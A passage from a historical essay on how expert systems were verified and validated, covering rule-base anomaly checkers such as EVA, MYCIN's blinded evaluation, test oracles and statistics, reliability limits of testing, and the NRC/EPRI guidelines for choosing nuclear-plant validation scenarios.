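EVA's main addition was a language for semantic constraints, which are facts about the subject that the rules leave unstated. A developer could declare that "sub" and "submarine" mean the same thing, that a submarine is a kind of ship, or that nobody can be both a boy and a girl. EVA could then detect a conflict between a rule concluding "submarine" and a rule concluding "not a ship". Other constraints set the legal range of a number or limited how many courses a student could take. EVA also checked the constraints against one another. For example, if a person's age must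 be between 1 and 110, the range for a child's age cannot start at 0.

EVA looked for contradictions by trying to prove that all the members of each declared incompatibility could hold at once. It assumed whatever input values the proof needed, so a successful proof also listed the inputs that would produce the contradiction. Sometimes the developer had to say whether those inputs were possible. Suppose that under one rule big new things are expensive, and under another big broken things are not. The two rules conflict only for something big, new and broken. If the developer said that no such thing could exist, EVA would store the answer as a new constraint.

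Two further modules checked for missing or wrong knowledge. Given classes for boys, men and women, the omission checker would prompt the developer to consider whether there should be one for girls. The rule refiner tested rules on particular examples. In the paper's example, the starting rule is that any man can be president of the United States. The refiner presents Sam, who is 22, and Ray, who was born in France. The developer rejects both and adds conditions on age and birthplace. The refiner then presents Sara, a 37-year-old born in the United States, and the developer changes "man" to "person".

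EVA was also meant to generate tests. It would represent the rule base as a graph, with an arc wherever the conclusion of one rule matched a condition of another, and choose inputs that respected the constraints and used every arc at least once. Covering every arc is a useful minimum, but it can miss many faults. In the cooling example, cases 1 and 13 together fire all six rules, and the advice looks sensible in both.

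When Stachowitz and colleagues wrote about EVA, they had prototypes of its structure, logic and semantics checkers for one rule language and were still designing most of the rest. Preece and colleagues later complained that papers on EVA showed only toy examples and did not always separate finished work from future work. That makes it hard to say how well EVA would have handled a large rule base.

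### The cost of checking everything

The fastest checks examine each rule once, for example to find a condition that nothing can satisfy. Doubling the number of rules roughly doubles the work. Comparing every pair of n rules takes n(n − 1)/2 comparisons, so doubling the number of rules roughly quadruples the work, but a computer can still do it easily.

Following every chain of rules is much harder, because the work can grow exponentially. Forty yes-or-no inputs have 2<sup>40</sup> combinations, or about 1.1 trillion. At a thousand runs per second, trying them all would take about 35 years. KB-Reducer has an even higher theoretical limit of 3<sup>n</sup> sets for n inputs, since a set can require an input to be true, require it to be false, or leave it out. If the rules use the full power of first-order logic, with variables and functions, no program can settle every case.

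The worst case seems to have been rare in practice. KB-Reducer took ten hours of processor time to check 570 rules, and generated 35,000 sets of inputs. Reaching the theoretical limit would have required rules that distinguished every possible combination of inputs, and people don't write rule bases like that. Preece reports that none of the seven systems Boeing had checked with a later version came near the limit, although the tool still needed a lot of computing time.

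The number of rules is a poor guide to how long a check will take. Tsai and colleagues list a program that checked 10,562 rules in under six minutes and another that needed up to 20 hours for 334. The first handled only simple propositional logic, while the second also handled certainty factors. Preece and Shinghal found that the time depended mainly on how many conditions the rules had and how long the chains of rules were. The chains in their five systems were short, which kept a full check practical.

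### Dividing the rules

Dividing a rule base into parts can also reduce the work of checking it. The Federal Highway Administration handbook illustrates this with an investment advice program that has six rules and asks four yes-or-no questions. Two questions, about lottery tickets and stocks, determine the client's tolerance for risk. Two more, about a boat and a luxury car, determine whether the client has spare income. The last two rules combine these findings to recommend either stocks or a bank account.

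Checking the adviser as a whole takes sixteen cases. Dividing it into three parts with two inputs each takes 4 + 4 + 4 = 12, which is 25 percent fewer. The reduction grows quickly with size. Suppose forty inputs fall into ten groups of four, and each group passes a single yes-or-no finding to the final rules. The groups then need 10 × 16 = 160 cases and the final rules need 2<sup>10</sup> = 1,024, or 1,184 in total instead of about a trillion.

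This only works if each part produces exactly one value for every finding that the next part needs, whatever the inputs. If the final rules also give exactly one answer for every combination of findings, the whole system is complete and consistent.

Numerical inputs need not create too many cases to check either. If the rules only test whether a pressure is above 50 or above 100, the checker has three ranges to consider, however finely the instrument measures. The handbook calls such groups of equivalent inputs Hoffman regions, after an agency employee who suggested the idea.

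The handbook recommends dividing a system along lines that a specialist recognizes. If no specialist is available, a developer can make a matrix that shows which variables directly affect which others. Multiplying the matrix by itself reveals effects that pass through one intermediate variable, and further multiplication reveals longer chains. Variables that depend on much the same inputs probably belong in the same part of the system.

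Dividing some rule bases into parts doesn't reduce the number of cases to check. In the cooling example, the rules about leaks have two inputs, so they have four cases. The rules about advice need the coolant level, the floor reading and both pumps, so they have sixteen. Checking the parts takes twenty cases, four more than checking the whole, because both parts use the floor reading.

The agency tried its methods with pen and paper on PAMEX, a pavement-maintenance system with 327 rules and 20 input variables. The analysis found programming errors that PAMEX's developers and users had not known about. PAMEX was a favorable case because three initial questions, each with three possible answers, divided its problems into 27 separate regions.

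### Consistent, complete and false

The handbook's investment adviser is complete and consistent, but it fails one of its requirements, to recommend only investments that the client can afford. It infers that a client who has a boat or a luxury car has spare income, and the handbook acknowledges that a financial expert would reject this inference. Preece notes that anomaly checkers work from the form of the rules and use only the information about the real world that people declare to them.

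The cooling example can go wrong in the same way. Suppose that the developer deletes rules 2 and 4, and adds "the pressure is normal" to the conditions of rule 6. To fill the remaining gap, the developer writes a new rule:

7. IF the pressure is normal AND the floor is dry AND both pumps have stopped, THEN advise the operator to carry on.

All sixteen cases now have exactly one piece of advice, and the rule base has no redundant rules or cycles. But in case 16 nothing is pumping coolant, and the advice is to carry on. The rule base would have passed the same checks if the developer had written "shut down" instead.

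## What could testing show about an expert system?

A dynamic test runs the system on chosen inputs and checks its outputs. It would expose the mistake in the cooling rules if the tester tried the case with both pumps stopped and knew the right advice. Testers therefore had to decide what counted as a right answer and how many cases were enough. Early developers seldom decided either with much care. *Validation of Expert System Performance* (1986), a Virginia Tech report, describes most validation up to then as ad hoc, informal and in some cases "of dubious value".

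### Who knows the right answer?

An oracle is whatever supplies the correct answer for judging a test result. A calculator can serve as the oracle for a payroll program. In *The Problem of Evaluation*, MYCIN's builders considered two oracles for its advice on infections: what turned out to be wrong with the patient, and what a specialist would conclude from the same information.

MYCIN's builders counted its advice as correct when it agreed with the specialists, even if both turned out to be wrong. If MYCIN recommended drugs against the four most likely bacteria and the laboratory later found a fifth, so rare that no specialist expected it, the advice would still have been reasonable. Patients' outcomes were also an unreliable measure, because patients sometimes die under the best available treatment and sometimes recover under the wrong one.

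Advice can also change the outcome it predicts. *Performing and Managing Expert System Validation* (O'Keefe and O'Leary, 1993) repeats an example from a 1987 paper by O'Keefe, Balci and Smith on validating performance. An expert predicts that a company will do badly, so the bank withdraws its support, and a year later the company is doing badly. At a reactor, an operator who acts on a correct warning may instead prevent the event that would have confirmed it.

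Using specialists as the oracle was also difficult. In MYCIN's first evaluation, five Stanford physicians reviewed its advice on 15 cases and approved just under 75 percent of it. In the second, ten judges, half of them from outside Stanford, reviewed 15 patients and again approved about 75 percent, although the rules had improved considerably in between. Nobody knew what score a good physician would have received. The judges also knew they were assessing a computer, and one objected that it lacked "an adequate sense of how sick this patient is".

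### The blinded evaluation of MYCIN

The third evaluation dealt with both problems. In *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979) had a physician who did not know MYCIN's methods choose ten meningitis patients from hospital records. All were hard to diagnose, and the ten had to include tuberculous, fungal, viral and bacterial cases. MYCIN, five Stanford faculty specialists, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student each prescribed drugs from written summaries of the cases. The treatments the patients had actually received made a tenth set of prescriptions.

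Eight specialists from other institutions then rated all 100 prescriptions, which came in random order and in a common format. They did not know that one of the prescribers was a program.

| Prescriber | Acceptable ratings (of 80) | Cases acceptable to most judges (of 10) | Cases where the drugs missed a treatable infection |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Highest-rated faculty member | 50 (62.5%) | 5 | 1 |
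| Treatment actually given | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
| Lowest-rated faculty member | 34 (42.5%) | 3 | 0 |
| Student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

The faculty averaged 55.5 percent. MYCIN's lead of two ratings over the best faculty member is far too small to show that it was better, but the study is good evidence that MYCIN was about as good as the faculty at this task.

The last column uses the oracle that MYCIN's builders had rejected, and it ranks the prescribers differently. The faculty member the judges rated lowest never missed an infection, while the one they rated highest missed one. The hospital's own physicians missed none either, but often by prescribing several broad drugs at once. In six of the ten cases they gave two or three drugs where one or none would have been enough.

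A later analysis of the same ratings showed that the specialists were an inconsistent oracle. Two randomly chosen judges disagreed about whether a prescription was acceptable roughly four times in ten. In 15 of the 800 ratings, a judge rejected a treatment identical to their own, and in 22 a judge rated identical treatments differently, perhaps because of the doses, which the judges were supposed to ignore. With judges this inconsistent, 65 percent may be close to the best score anyone could get. That is useful to a physician deciding whether to consult MYCIN or a colleague, but much less useful to a safety reviewer who wants to know how often the advice is wrong.

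### Cheaper oracles and flattering scores

O'Keefe and O'Leary called this kind of blinded comparison a Turing test and thought it the most suitable method for many expert systems, though it takes a lot of specialists' time. They rejected the convenient alternative of asking the specialist who supplied the rules to approve the system.

Old cases with a recorded expert decision are cheaper, but the expert may have been wrong. One of the two men had worked on a system for selecting personnel, and its tests revealed several cases that the earlier expert had misjudged. If there are no old cases, developers can invent some, but they will be tempted to choose ones that the system handles well. For a control system, a simulator can replace the plant during testing, but the simulator is also a model, so a system that does well on it may do worse on the real plant.

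Some tests can find errors even when the tester doesn't know the full answer. If a certain figure should make no difference to the advice, a tester can set it to its extremes and see whether the advice changes. Chang and Stachowitz, in *Testing Expert Systems*, describe a test that pours two gallons into a two-gallon container twice. A tester who doesn't know the best way to pour the water can still tell that any program reporting success has a wrong rule, because the container must have overflowed.

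Even with a good oracle, a score can mislead. In one of O'Keefe and O'Leary's examples, a system and an expert sort 20 cases into three categories and agree on 13 of them, or 65 percent. But each puts 65 percent of the cases into the same large category, so they would often agree by luck. Multiplying their shares for each category and adding the results gives the agreement expected by chance:

0.65 × 0.65 + 0.25 × 0.20 + 0.10 × 0.15 = 0.4875

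The kappa statistic compares the agreement beyond chance with the most that was possible:

(0.65 − 0.4875) / (1 − 0.4875) ≈ 0.32

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. With only 20 cases, even a kappa of 0.32 is not statistically distinguishable from 0.

O'Keefe and O'Leary's example of a significance test is more worrying. A system and an expert each score ten cases on a scale from −5 to +5. The system's scores are lower by 0.51 on average, with a 90 percent confidence interval from about −1.16 to 0.14. The system passes as valid because the interval contains zero, even though it scored one case −1.0 that the expert scored +1.5. Under this test, a system counts as valid unless the data show otherwise. A smaller sample generally gives a wider interval, so a developer can improve the odds of passing by testing fewer cases. O'Keefe and O'Leary do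 warn that results from small samples need careful interpretation. They also distinguish the builder's risk, that a valid system is rejected, from the user's risk, that an invalid one is accepted. They wanted the user's risk to be virtually zero for a medical system, but this test mainly limits the builder's risk.

### Choosing the cases

O'Keefe, Balci and Smith argued that the number of test cases mattered less than how well those cases covered the situations the system would have to handle.

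Function-based testing derives test cases from what the system is supposed to do. Chang and Stachowitz, who worked on Lockheed's EVA, illustrate it with a program that answers questions about airline seats. There may be no flight to a city, one flight or several, and each may be full or open. Combining these possibilities gives six tests. In one of them, one flight is full and another is open, which matches two lines of the specification. Read literally, those lines require the program to list the open flight and also print "Sold out". Working out the test therefore exposes a conflict in the specification before anyone has run the program. However, the method needs a specification, and many expert system projects had none.

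Structure-based testing takes its cases from the rules, usually with the aim of firing each rule at least once. Chang and Stachowitz show this with eight rules that grade a quiz. Four imaginary students, with scores of 50, 75, 80 and 100 percent, are enough to fire all eight. If the programmer had written "above 90" for an A instead of "90 or above", all four tests would still pass, but a student with exactly 90 would get no grade, because the rule for a B requires less than 90.

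As in the cooling example, tests that fire every rule can still miss faults that arise from combinations of rules. O'Keefe, Balci and Smith mention two drugs that are each safe to prescribe but dangerous together. If one test patient needs the first drug and another needs the second, both get the right prescription and every rule fires. The fault appears only when a patient needs both drugs. Ten rules that can each fire or not fire independently have 1,024 combinations, and a single test that fires all ten would score 100 percent for rule coverage while testing only one combination.

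*Applications of Rule-Base Coverage Measures to Expert System Evaluation* (Barr, 1997) offered five measures between these extremes. The easiest requires the tests to reach every final conclusion. Three others require them to cover every intermediate conclusion, every possible pairing of an intermediate conclusion with a final one, and every possible pairing of an input with a final conclusion. The strictest requires them to use every link between rules at least once, which was also the goal set for EVA's test generator. Barr thought it usually unreasonable to expect testers to try every combination. She also pointed out that developers quoted their test scores as if they applied to the whole rule base, rather than only to the parts the tests had exercised. If realistic tests never reach some of the rules, either the tests are too narrow or the rules are unnecessary, and someone who knows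 the subject has to decide which. Researchers also built programs, such as SYCOJET, to generate structural tests automatically.

Random testing samples cases from actual use, in the proportions in which they occur. It is the only one of these methods that allows a direct estimate of how often the system will fail in service. But routine cases dominate the sample. O'Keefe and O'Leary reported that about 4 percent of American firms went bankrupt in a year, so a program that never predicted a bankruptcy would be right about 96 percent of the time. Yu and colleagues avoided a random sample of meningitis patients for a similar reason, since it might have contained too little variety. For severe reactor accidents, there is hardly any actual use to sample, so testers needed validation scenarios, realistic tests of the whole system in situations known to be demanding. The nuclear industry later got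 a method for choosing these scenarios.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose that a system fails on a fraction p of the cases it meets in service, and that a tester draws n of those cases independently. The chance that all n pass is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. The 95 percent upper bound on p is the value at which this chance has fallen to 5 percent:

p = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/n</sup> ≈ 3/n

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

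| Cases passed, with no failures | Exact upper bound on failures | 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 30% |
| 26 | 11% | 12% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 0.3% |
| 10,000 | 0.030% | 0.03% |

A system that fails on one case in nine would still have about a 5 percent chance of passing all 26 cases. If a system fails one of the 26, the upper bound on its failure rate rises to about 17 percent. Repairing the faulty rule doesn't lower the bound, because the repair may have broken something else. MYCIN's builders recommended rerunning a library of old cases after every change. This is a sensible way to catch such damage, but those cases are no longer an independent sample, because the developers have already adjusted the rules to pass them. The formula also does not apply to MYCIN's ten meningitis cases, because the physician chose them for their difficulty.

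For a system that runs continuously, testers count hours instead of cases. If the system fails at a constant rate of λ per hour, the chance that it runs for t hours without failing is e<sup>−λt</sup>. To show with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below one failure per billion hours, a tester needs about three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years.

Two papers published in 1993 set out the general argument. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini wrote that the most frequently quoted requirement was a limit of one catastrophic failure per billion hours. It was used for civil airliners, although the official figure left out software faults. They did not think the limit absurd, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would still have about a 10 percent chance of at least one such failure. In *The Infeasibility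 of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli took a requirement ten times stricter and calculated that a tester would wait an average of 1.14 million years to see one failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would cut the wait to 114 years, but they thought budgets rarely allowed more than ten copies.

They also looked for ways around the problem. A system that receives one input a day but processes it in a tenth of a second could in theory complete the necessary tests in 1.32 years, and an accident adviser might look like such a system. But the lack of a quick oracle matters most here, because somebody has to judge the answers to more than 400 million tests. A specialist who spent one minute on each would need almost 800 years without a break.

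Another idea was to fix faults as testing found them and extrapolate the system's future reliability from the improvement. Littlewood and Strigini show diminishing returns from this in data from a military-style command and control system. Faults that show up often are found first, and the rest take longer and longer to find. After 40 failures, the total testing time was 22 times the expected time to the next failure, and after 130 failures it was 70 times.

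A third idea was to have separate teams write versions of the same program and take a vote among the outputs. If the versions failed independently, they would seldom fail on the same input. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 versions ran on a million inputs and failed on the same input much more often than independence would predict.

These limits on testing also apply to other software. Butler and Finelli wrote about life-critical software of any kind, and Littlewood and Strigini extended the argument to any design of similar complexity, including designs built purely in hardware. A reviewer who rejected a rule base because testing could not prove a failure rate as low as one in a billion hours would have had to reject a Fortran program on the same grounds.

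### Settling for a weaker claim

The difficulty of testing depends largely on how low a failure rate the tests must support. Running about 3,000 independent cases without a failure would be laborious but possible, and would support a claim of fewer than one failure in a thousand. That might be enough for a system with little authority, such as one that advises on repairs. O'Keefe and O'Leary thought that developers could even let users find the errors in such a system, as long as mistakes did little harm and users could recognize them, for instance because the machine still didn't work after the repair.

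Analysis can also reduce the amount of testing. The cooling rules have only sixteen possible cases, so an engineer could judge all of them and would need no statistics. In a larger system, engineers can run one test for each range of readings that the rules treat alike. The engineer's judgment may still be wrong, and the argument covers only the rules, not the sensors or the inference engine.

Littlewood and Strigini agreed that combining different kinds of evidence should support a stronger claim than testing alone, but not one as strong as the airliner figure. Some uses need much less dependability. They mentioned robotic surgery, where human surgeons fail often enough that a moderately dependable machine could reduce the risk.

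A person who checks the advice can reduce the risk further, though it is hard to say by how much. Suppose that an adviser is wrong in at most one emergency in a thousand, and that operators usually catch nine out of ten wrong answers. If that catch rate holds for the adviser's errors in emergencies, at most one emergency in 10,000 will involve an uncorrected error. The rate may be lower, because a confusing accident that the rules handle wrongly may well confuse the operator too, much as the same inputs caused several of Knight and Leveson's programs to fail.

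## How did the US nuclear regulator and the power industry approach the problem?

The nuclear industry could sometimes do without an oracle, because reactor crews already work from written emergency procedures. *Expert systems and nuclear safety* proposed verifying the design of a procedure tracker, a program that follows these procedures, against the paper version, which already contains the tracker's knowledge and rules. A program that diagnoses faults usually has no such document to verify against, so the industry needed a method that would work for both kinds of program.

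### From two reports to eight volumes

EPRI published two reports on verifying and validating expert systems, NP-5236 in July 1987 and NP-5978 in August 1988. The second, *Verification and validation of expert systems for nuclear power plant applications*, set out a method that combined the new rule-checking techniques with what seemed useful from conventional practice. It limited verification to errors that builders make when they turn their plan into a design and then into code, so only validation can catch a specialist's mistake that the builders copied faithfully. The method was based on little experience because few expert systems were in operational use, especially in critical applications.

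In November 1990, papers at an American Nuclear Society meeting in Washington described the joint project between EPRI and the NRC. The plan in *Expert system verification and validation for nuclear power industry applications* was to determine how far conventional methods applied, develop new ones for the knowledge base, and test the results on real systems. Another paper from the meeting, *Expert system verification and validation techniques for the utility industry* (1990), argued that no single technique would be enough and that utilities should require a series of them from developers, from automated consistency checks to statistically supported performance criteria. Such a requirement would have broken the circle Green and Keyes described, in which customers did not ask for verification and so nobody learned how to do it.

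The contractor, Science Applications International Corporation (SAIC), began by surveying existing practice. For the survey of expert systems, Miller and colleagues interviewed developers by telephone, visited sites and searched the literature. They found that verification and validation were much less common for expert systems than for conventional software. Developers who did any usually waited until the system was complete, then tested it on cases chosen without a plan.

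The NRC published the finished guidelines in March 1995 as NUREG/CR-6316, and EPRI published its own edition in May. The guidelines were a contractor's recommendations with no legal force, and following them did not guarantee that the NRC would approve a utility's system. The NRC edition, including the bibliography volume by Miller and colleagues, carries a notice that the views expressed are not necessarily those of the government.

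### 153 techniques and 52 kinds of defect

For the project, Miller and colleagues identified 153 techniques for checking conventional software and 52 types of defect, and assessed which techniques could detect which defects. Their central conclusion was that conventional techniques worked well for every component of an expert system except the knowledge base.

An expert system's inference engine is an ordinary program, usually written in an ordinary programming language, and so are the screens, the databases and the code that reads the instruments. A tester can check the engine against a specification of how it should select and fire rules. The knowledge base is different because it may contain false information about reactors.

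Coverage of the conventional defects was generous. According to Miller and colleagues, each type of defect was covered by at least 21 techniques and at most 50, while a single technique covered anywhere from 2 types to all 52. These figures also set limits on the average technique:

52 × 21 / 153 ≈ 7 types, and 52 × 50 / 153 ≈ 17 types

A typical technique therefore missed most types of defect, so a reviewer needed to use several. Such a count also does not measure how often a technique finds the defects it can in principle detect.

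The survey of expert systems had found four static methods for checking the knowledge base that were missing from the conventional list. The project added some of its own, including one that checks the meaning of the rules as well as their form. In a twenty-person experiment, which EPRI published with the guidelines, people who used checking tools found more defects in less time.

Miller and colleagues said that the guidelines also applied to neural networks and genetic algorithms, because much of any such system is conventional code. That reasoning holds for the code around a neural network but not for its trained weights, which contain what the network has learned. The weights serve the same function as a knowledge base, the one component that the conventional techniques did not cover.

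### Choosing what to check, and how strictly

No project could afford 153 techniques, so the guidelines had to say which ones to use. In the user's manual, Miller and colleagues ask the reader to settle three things:

1. **How strict must the checking be?** The answer is one of three classes, which depend on the system's complexity and the integrity it requires. Class 1 is the strictest.
2. **What stage has development reached?** The choices are requirements, design and implementation.
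3. **Which component comes next?** It may be the knowledge base, a highly reusable part such as the inference engine, or conventional software. The team can also test the system as a whole.

The answers lead to one of 16 packages. According to Miller and colleagues, each package lists the recommended methods in order and explains what assurance each provides. It also covers the qualifications the team needs, how far to apply each method, what to measure, and when to accept, conditionally accept or reject the system. Eleven of the more important methods come with detailed instructions.

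An earlier version, *Guidelines for the Verification and Validation of AI Systems* (Miller, 1993), was larger. It covered 28 situations, 27 of them combinations of the three factors and one for maintenance. It recommended 31 techniques and gave detailed procedures for 18. The final version had only 16 packages, so some combinations must have shared one.

Class 2 seems reasonable for a program that monitors a reactor's critical safety functions, such as cooling the core. The volume on validation scenarios by Miller and colleagues places safety parameter display systems in that class, and they do a similar job by showing a control room crew the readings that matter most for safety. If the program could also open valves by itself, there would be a strong case for Class 1. If the program is already written and the team wants to check its rules, the three answers are Class 2, implementation and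 knowledge base. When the team moves on to the inference engine, the third answer changes and the manual may specify a different package.

The class also affects how many validation scenarios the system should face at the end:

| Class | Scenarios recommended |
|---|---|
| 3 | A few that cover much of what the system does |
| 2 | More, to cover more functions and a wider range of inputs |
| 1 | Enough to explore anything that could lead to a hazard or catastrophic failure, or is otherwise very challenging |

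Miller and colleagues admitted that they had less information about Class 1 systems, which most needed guidance, and were less confident in their advice for them. Nearly all the programs they had surveyed for the scenario study were in Class 2.

### How the industry had been choosing scenarios

For the scenario study, Miller and colleagues looked for existing practices that expert system developers could copy. They contacted 11 organizations and reviewed 29 documents, which gave them information on 39 validations of nuclear software. Most of the programs were conventional ones that simulated reactor cores, coolant flow or accidents. The researchers thought this didn't matter, because a scenario tests what a system does, regardless of how it was programmed.

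They found no standard, regulation or guideline that specified the number or type of scenarios to use. Companies had internal quality procedures, which sometimes said who was responsible for the scenarios but not what they should be. Most programs had between 10 and 70 scenarios, though the number ranged from 2 to about 3,860. The highest number was for ANSYS, a general program for analyzing stress in structures, whose users could compare its results with thousands of textbook solutions.

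The program's developer usually made the choice, or its users did if the program had been revised, and somebody else then accepted the result. Miller and colleagues considered this acceptable for expert systems because an independent person or organization would already have done the earlier testing. However, it gives people who know what the system does well partial control over the last test.

They sorted the scenarios into five types and ranked them by how closely each represented a real plant:

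| Rank | Type | Source of the scenario or expected answer | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Plant | Measurements at an operating reactor | Instruments drift, records have gaps, and most data come from normal operation |
| 2 | Test | Measurements at an experimental facility | The facility is usually a scaled-down version of a plant |
| 3 | Basics | A calculation from first principles | The situation is usually too simple |
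| 4 | Code | Another program that the industry trusts | The other program may be wrong |
| 5 | Licensing | Accidents that regulations or guidelines say to analyze | The assumptions are deliberately pessimistic, so no real measurements match them |

A sixth type, regression, reuses scenarios from any of the other five to check that a change has not broken something that used to work. For software with only minor modifications, regression scenarios come first.

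Licensing scenarios were the most frequently used type in the survey, at 33 percent, followed by plant scenarios at 27 percent and test scenarios at 20 percent. Miller and colleagues still ranked licensing scenarios last because they were the least realistic, but their procedure made every applicable one compulsory. For a new system, a team was to start with plant scenarios and move down the ranking if those ran out, did not cover the system's intended uses, or were unsuitable for some other reason.

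If the team still had too few test scenarios, it could write its own. It would pick a situation that experienced engineers would recognize as difficult, invent an event that triggers it, and work out how the plant should respond if the system behaves properly. It would also choose a suitable end state for the system to reach. These steps produced both the test and its oracle, the expected result used to judge the system.

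The evidence for the procedure was mostly existing practice. Miller and colleagues did not measure how many faults different sets of scenarios would find. They presumed that a program's scenarios had been adequate if the NRC had accepted the program. Their criterion for passing was also loose. A system passed if its results were in "reasonably close agreement" with the source, and passed conditionally if someone could explain any significant difference.

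### Sixteen scenarios for System A, 26 for System B

Miller and colleagues tried the procedure on two expert systems, which they called System A and System B. System A helped crews select and use emergency procedures at boiling water reactors, where the water boils in the reactor. The team used an early generic version of it, but the Kuosheng plant in Taiwan had installed a version adapted to its reactors.

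System B was for pressurized water reactors, which keep the water in the reactor under enough pressure to stop it from boiling. It showed the status of six critical safety functions. The NRC's own reactor safety team used it in the agency's operations center during an emergency at a plant. The NRC therefore owned a system that it also had to judge, much as NASA and the Air Force did.

| Scenarios | System A | System B |
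|---|---|---|
| Plant | 6 | 8 |
| Test | 0 | 0 |
| Basics | 0 | 6 |
| Code | 0 | 0 |
| Licensing | 10 | 12 |
| **Total** | **16** | **26** |

The plant scenarios were based on the NRC's files on real events. Utilities have to report abnormal events to the agency, which received about 1,900 such reports in 1991. It sent a special investigation or inspection team in response to only 16 of them. Those investigations were a particularly good source because they recorded events in much more detail than an ordinary report.

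System A's plant scenarios included a partial failure of the control rods to shut down Browns Ferry Unit 3 in Alabama and a loss of outside electricity at Vermont Yankee. System B's included the rupture of a steam generator tube at Ginna in New York in 1982 and the loss of all feedwater at Davis-Besse in Ohio in 1985. Feedwater is the water supplied to the steam generators, which remove heat from the reactor. These events were realistic and difficult, but people who wrote rules about reactor accidents probably knew them well. Passing therefore shows that a system can handle accidents the industry has already studied, which is a weaker result than handling an unexpected one.

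Each of the six basic scenarios for System B starts with the reactor at full power and introduces a problem that should affect one safety function. The pairs below follow the order of the source's two lists.

| Safety function | Problem introduced |
|---|---|
| Controlling the nuclear reaction | Five control rods are stuck out and boron injection fails |
| Keeping the right amount of coolant | The coolant level is at its maximum, and more is entering with no way to drain it or shut it off |
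| Controlling coolant pressure | A relief valve sticks open and the plant cools too fast |
| Moving coolant around the circuit | After a shutdown, one of the four coolant loops does not circulate like the others |
| Keeping the coolant system intact | Pressure rises above its permitted limit |
| Removing heat | One steam generator has too little water after a shutdown |

These tests are convenient because an engineer knows beforehand which warning should appear. They are less useful for finding errors that arise when several functions are impaired at once, though some of the plant events should test for these.

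For the licensing scenarios, the authors used two NRC documents that divide accidents into eight groups, such as a loss of coolant or a failure to shut down the reactor. They said System A's ten scenarios included at least one from each group, but none is plainly from the group for increases in the amount of coolant. System B's set does have one, in which the emergency pumps start by mistake while the reactor is running. If the gap in System A's set is real, a second reviewer with a checklist could have caught it.

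System B's total of 26 scenarios also departed from the procedure, which gave a suggested minimum of 12 to 20 per system. Miller and colleagues wrote that 26 met the suggested range, then explained that they had arbitrarily exceeded it to illustrate three types of scenario. The extra scenarios do no harm, but the explanation suggests that the range had no firm basis.

The authors called the procedure effective because it had produced a set of scenarios for each system, with an experienced nuclear engineer making the final choices. They recommended running the scenarios but reported no results. If System B's 26 scenarios had been a random sample, passing all of them would have put an upper limit of 11 percent on its failure rate, but the authors had picked them deliberately, so that limit would not apply.

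### Scenarios from the rules themselves

Running a validation scenario usually takes a simulator, a working system and several people's time. Miller and colleagues suggested a method that needs only the rules and a specialist. They stressed that they had neither fully designed nor tested it.

A program would first turn the rule base into a graph showing which rules can feed into others, as EVA was meant to do. It would then follow a path through the graph and describe it in plain language as a series of plant states and recommended actions. At each step, the specialist would say whether the state was possible, whether the action was right, and whether the rule had missing or unnecessary conditions.

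For the "corrected" cooling rules from earlier, which passed the static checks, the new method would display something like this: "The pressure is normal, the floor is dry and both pumps have stopped. Rule 7 advises the operator to carry on." An engineer would probably object at once, without having to read the rule language or wait for simulator time.

A large rule base has far too many paths for anyone to read them all, so Miller and colleagues proposed starting with the rules that matter most for safety or with the most complex rules, measured for instance by the number of conditions or negations. Checking a path that passes through several important rules would be especially efficient.

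The program could also alter rules to find out whether they were too general. Suppose one rule diagnoses a leak whenever pressure is low, without checking that the cooling circuit is full, but every rule that acts on a leak requires a full circuit. The program would add the condition "the circuit is not full" to the first rule and show the specialist the resulting leak diagnosis. If the specialist replies that the circuit should be full, the original rule was probably too general, because an empty circuit has low pressure even without a leak. A similar procedure would look for rules with too many conditions.

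Miller and colleagues expected a specialist to get through dozens or even hundreds of conditions in the time it takes to run one ordinary scenario. However, the method can only display rules that exist, so it would not have revealed the original gap in the cooling rules. It also follows one path at a time, so it could miss the rules' contradictory advice, because the path to each piece of advice looks sensible on its own. But Miller and colleagues wanted an automatic checker to examine the rules first, and a good one would find both faults.

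Without a simulator to calculate what the plant would do, the program might also describe states that could never occur. The specialist would have to recognize these and could waste a lot of time on them.

### The international view

The specialists the IAEA convened in Vienna in 1988 had taken a different position on standardization. Countries were at different stages in nuclear power and computing, and the specialists saw no benefit in recommending one approach for all of them. The working group on applications also found it very difficult to set regulatory constraints in such an active area of research. But according to the meeting's report, nothing justified the casual way people often developed expert systems, and the specialists wanted buyers and users to set standards that developers would have to meet.

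The working group listed some things an independent check could include. A reviewer should establish how much the system affects safety and how reliable it needs to be. This step resembles SAIC's assessment of integrity. The reviewer should also find out how sensitive the system is to changes in its input, and compare its knowledge with the plant's safety guidelines and instructions. Systems that advise in critical areas, such as emergency planning, would also have to keep up with a changing situation.

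The meeting recommended that developers divide the subject into smaller knowledge bases, check each one completely if it was small enough, and then test how they worked together, rather than leave one large check until the end. Developers would therefore have to decide how to divide the knowledge before anyone wrote the rules. The meeting's report acknowledged that the scientific literature had no definite solution and that its own advice was extrapolated from methods that had worked for large real-time systems. SAIC's guidelines went further and specified which methods to apply and in what order.

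The difficulty of validation also affected which uses the group favored. The group scored twelve possible applications on their benefits and on how achievable they were. A program to diagnose the cause of an automatic reactor shutdown scored highest on benefits, with 17, but tied for lowest on achievability, with 8. A database of experience from other plants scored 16 on benefits and 17 on achievability, and ranked first overall. The group said it had deliberately given low ratings to applications where validation was critical, because there was a significant chance that software errors would make them fail. This may help explain why most expert systems then operating in the power industry did modest jobs outside the control room, though the scores are not direct evidence of why utilities made their choices.

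The group also wanted validation to identify a system's limitations and warn users about cases that called for caution. SAIC's validation scenarios would not do this alone, because they covered only situations the system was meant to handle. The guidelines left other situations to the earlier tests, so operators would have had to learn from those results when to distrust the system's advice.

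## How did NASA and the Federal Aviation Administration approach it?

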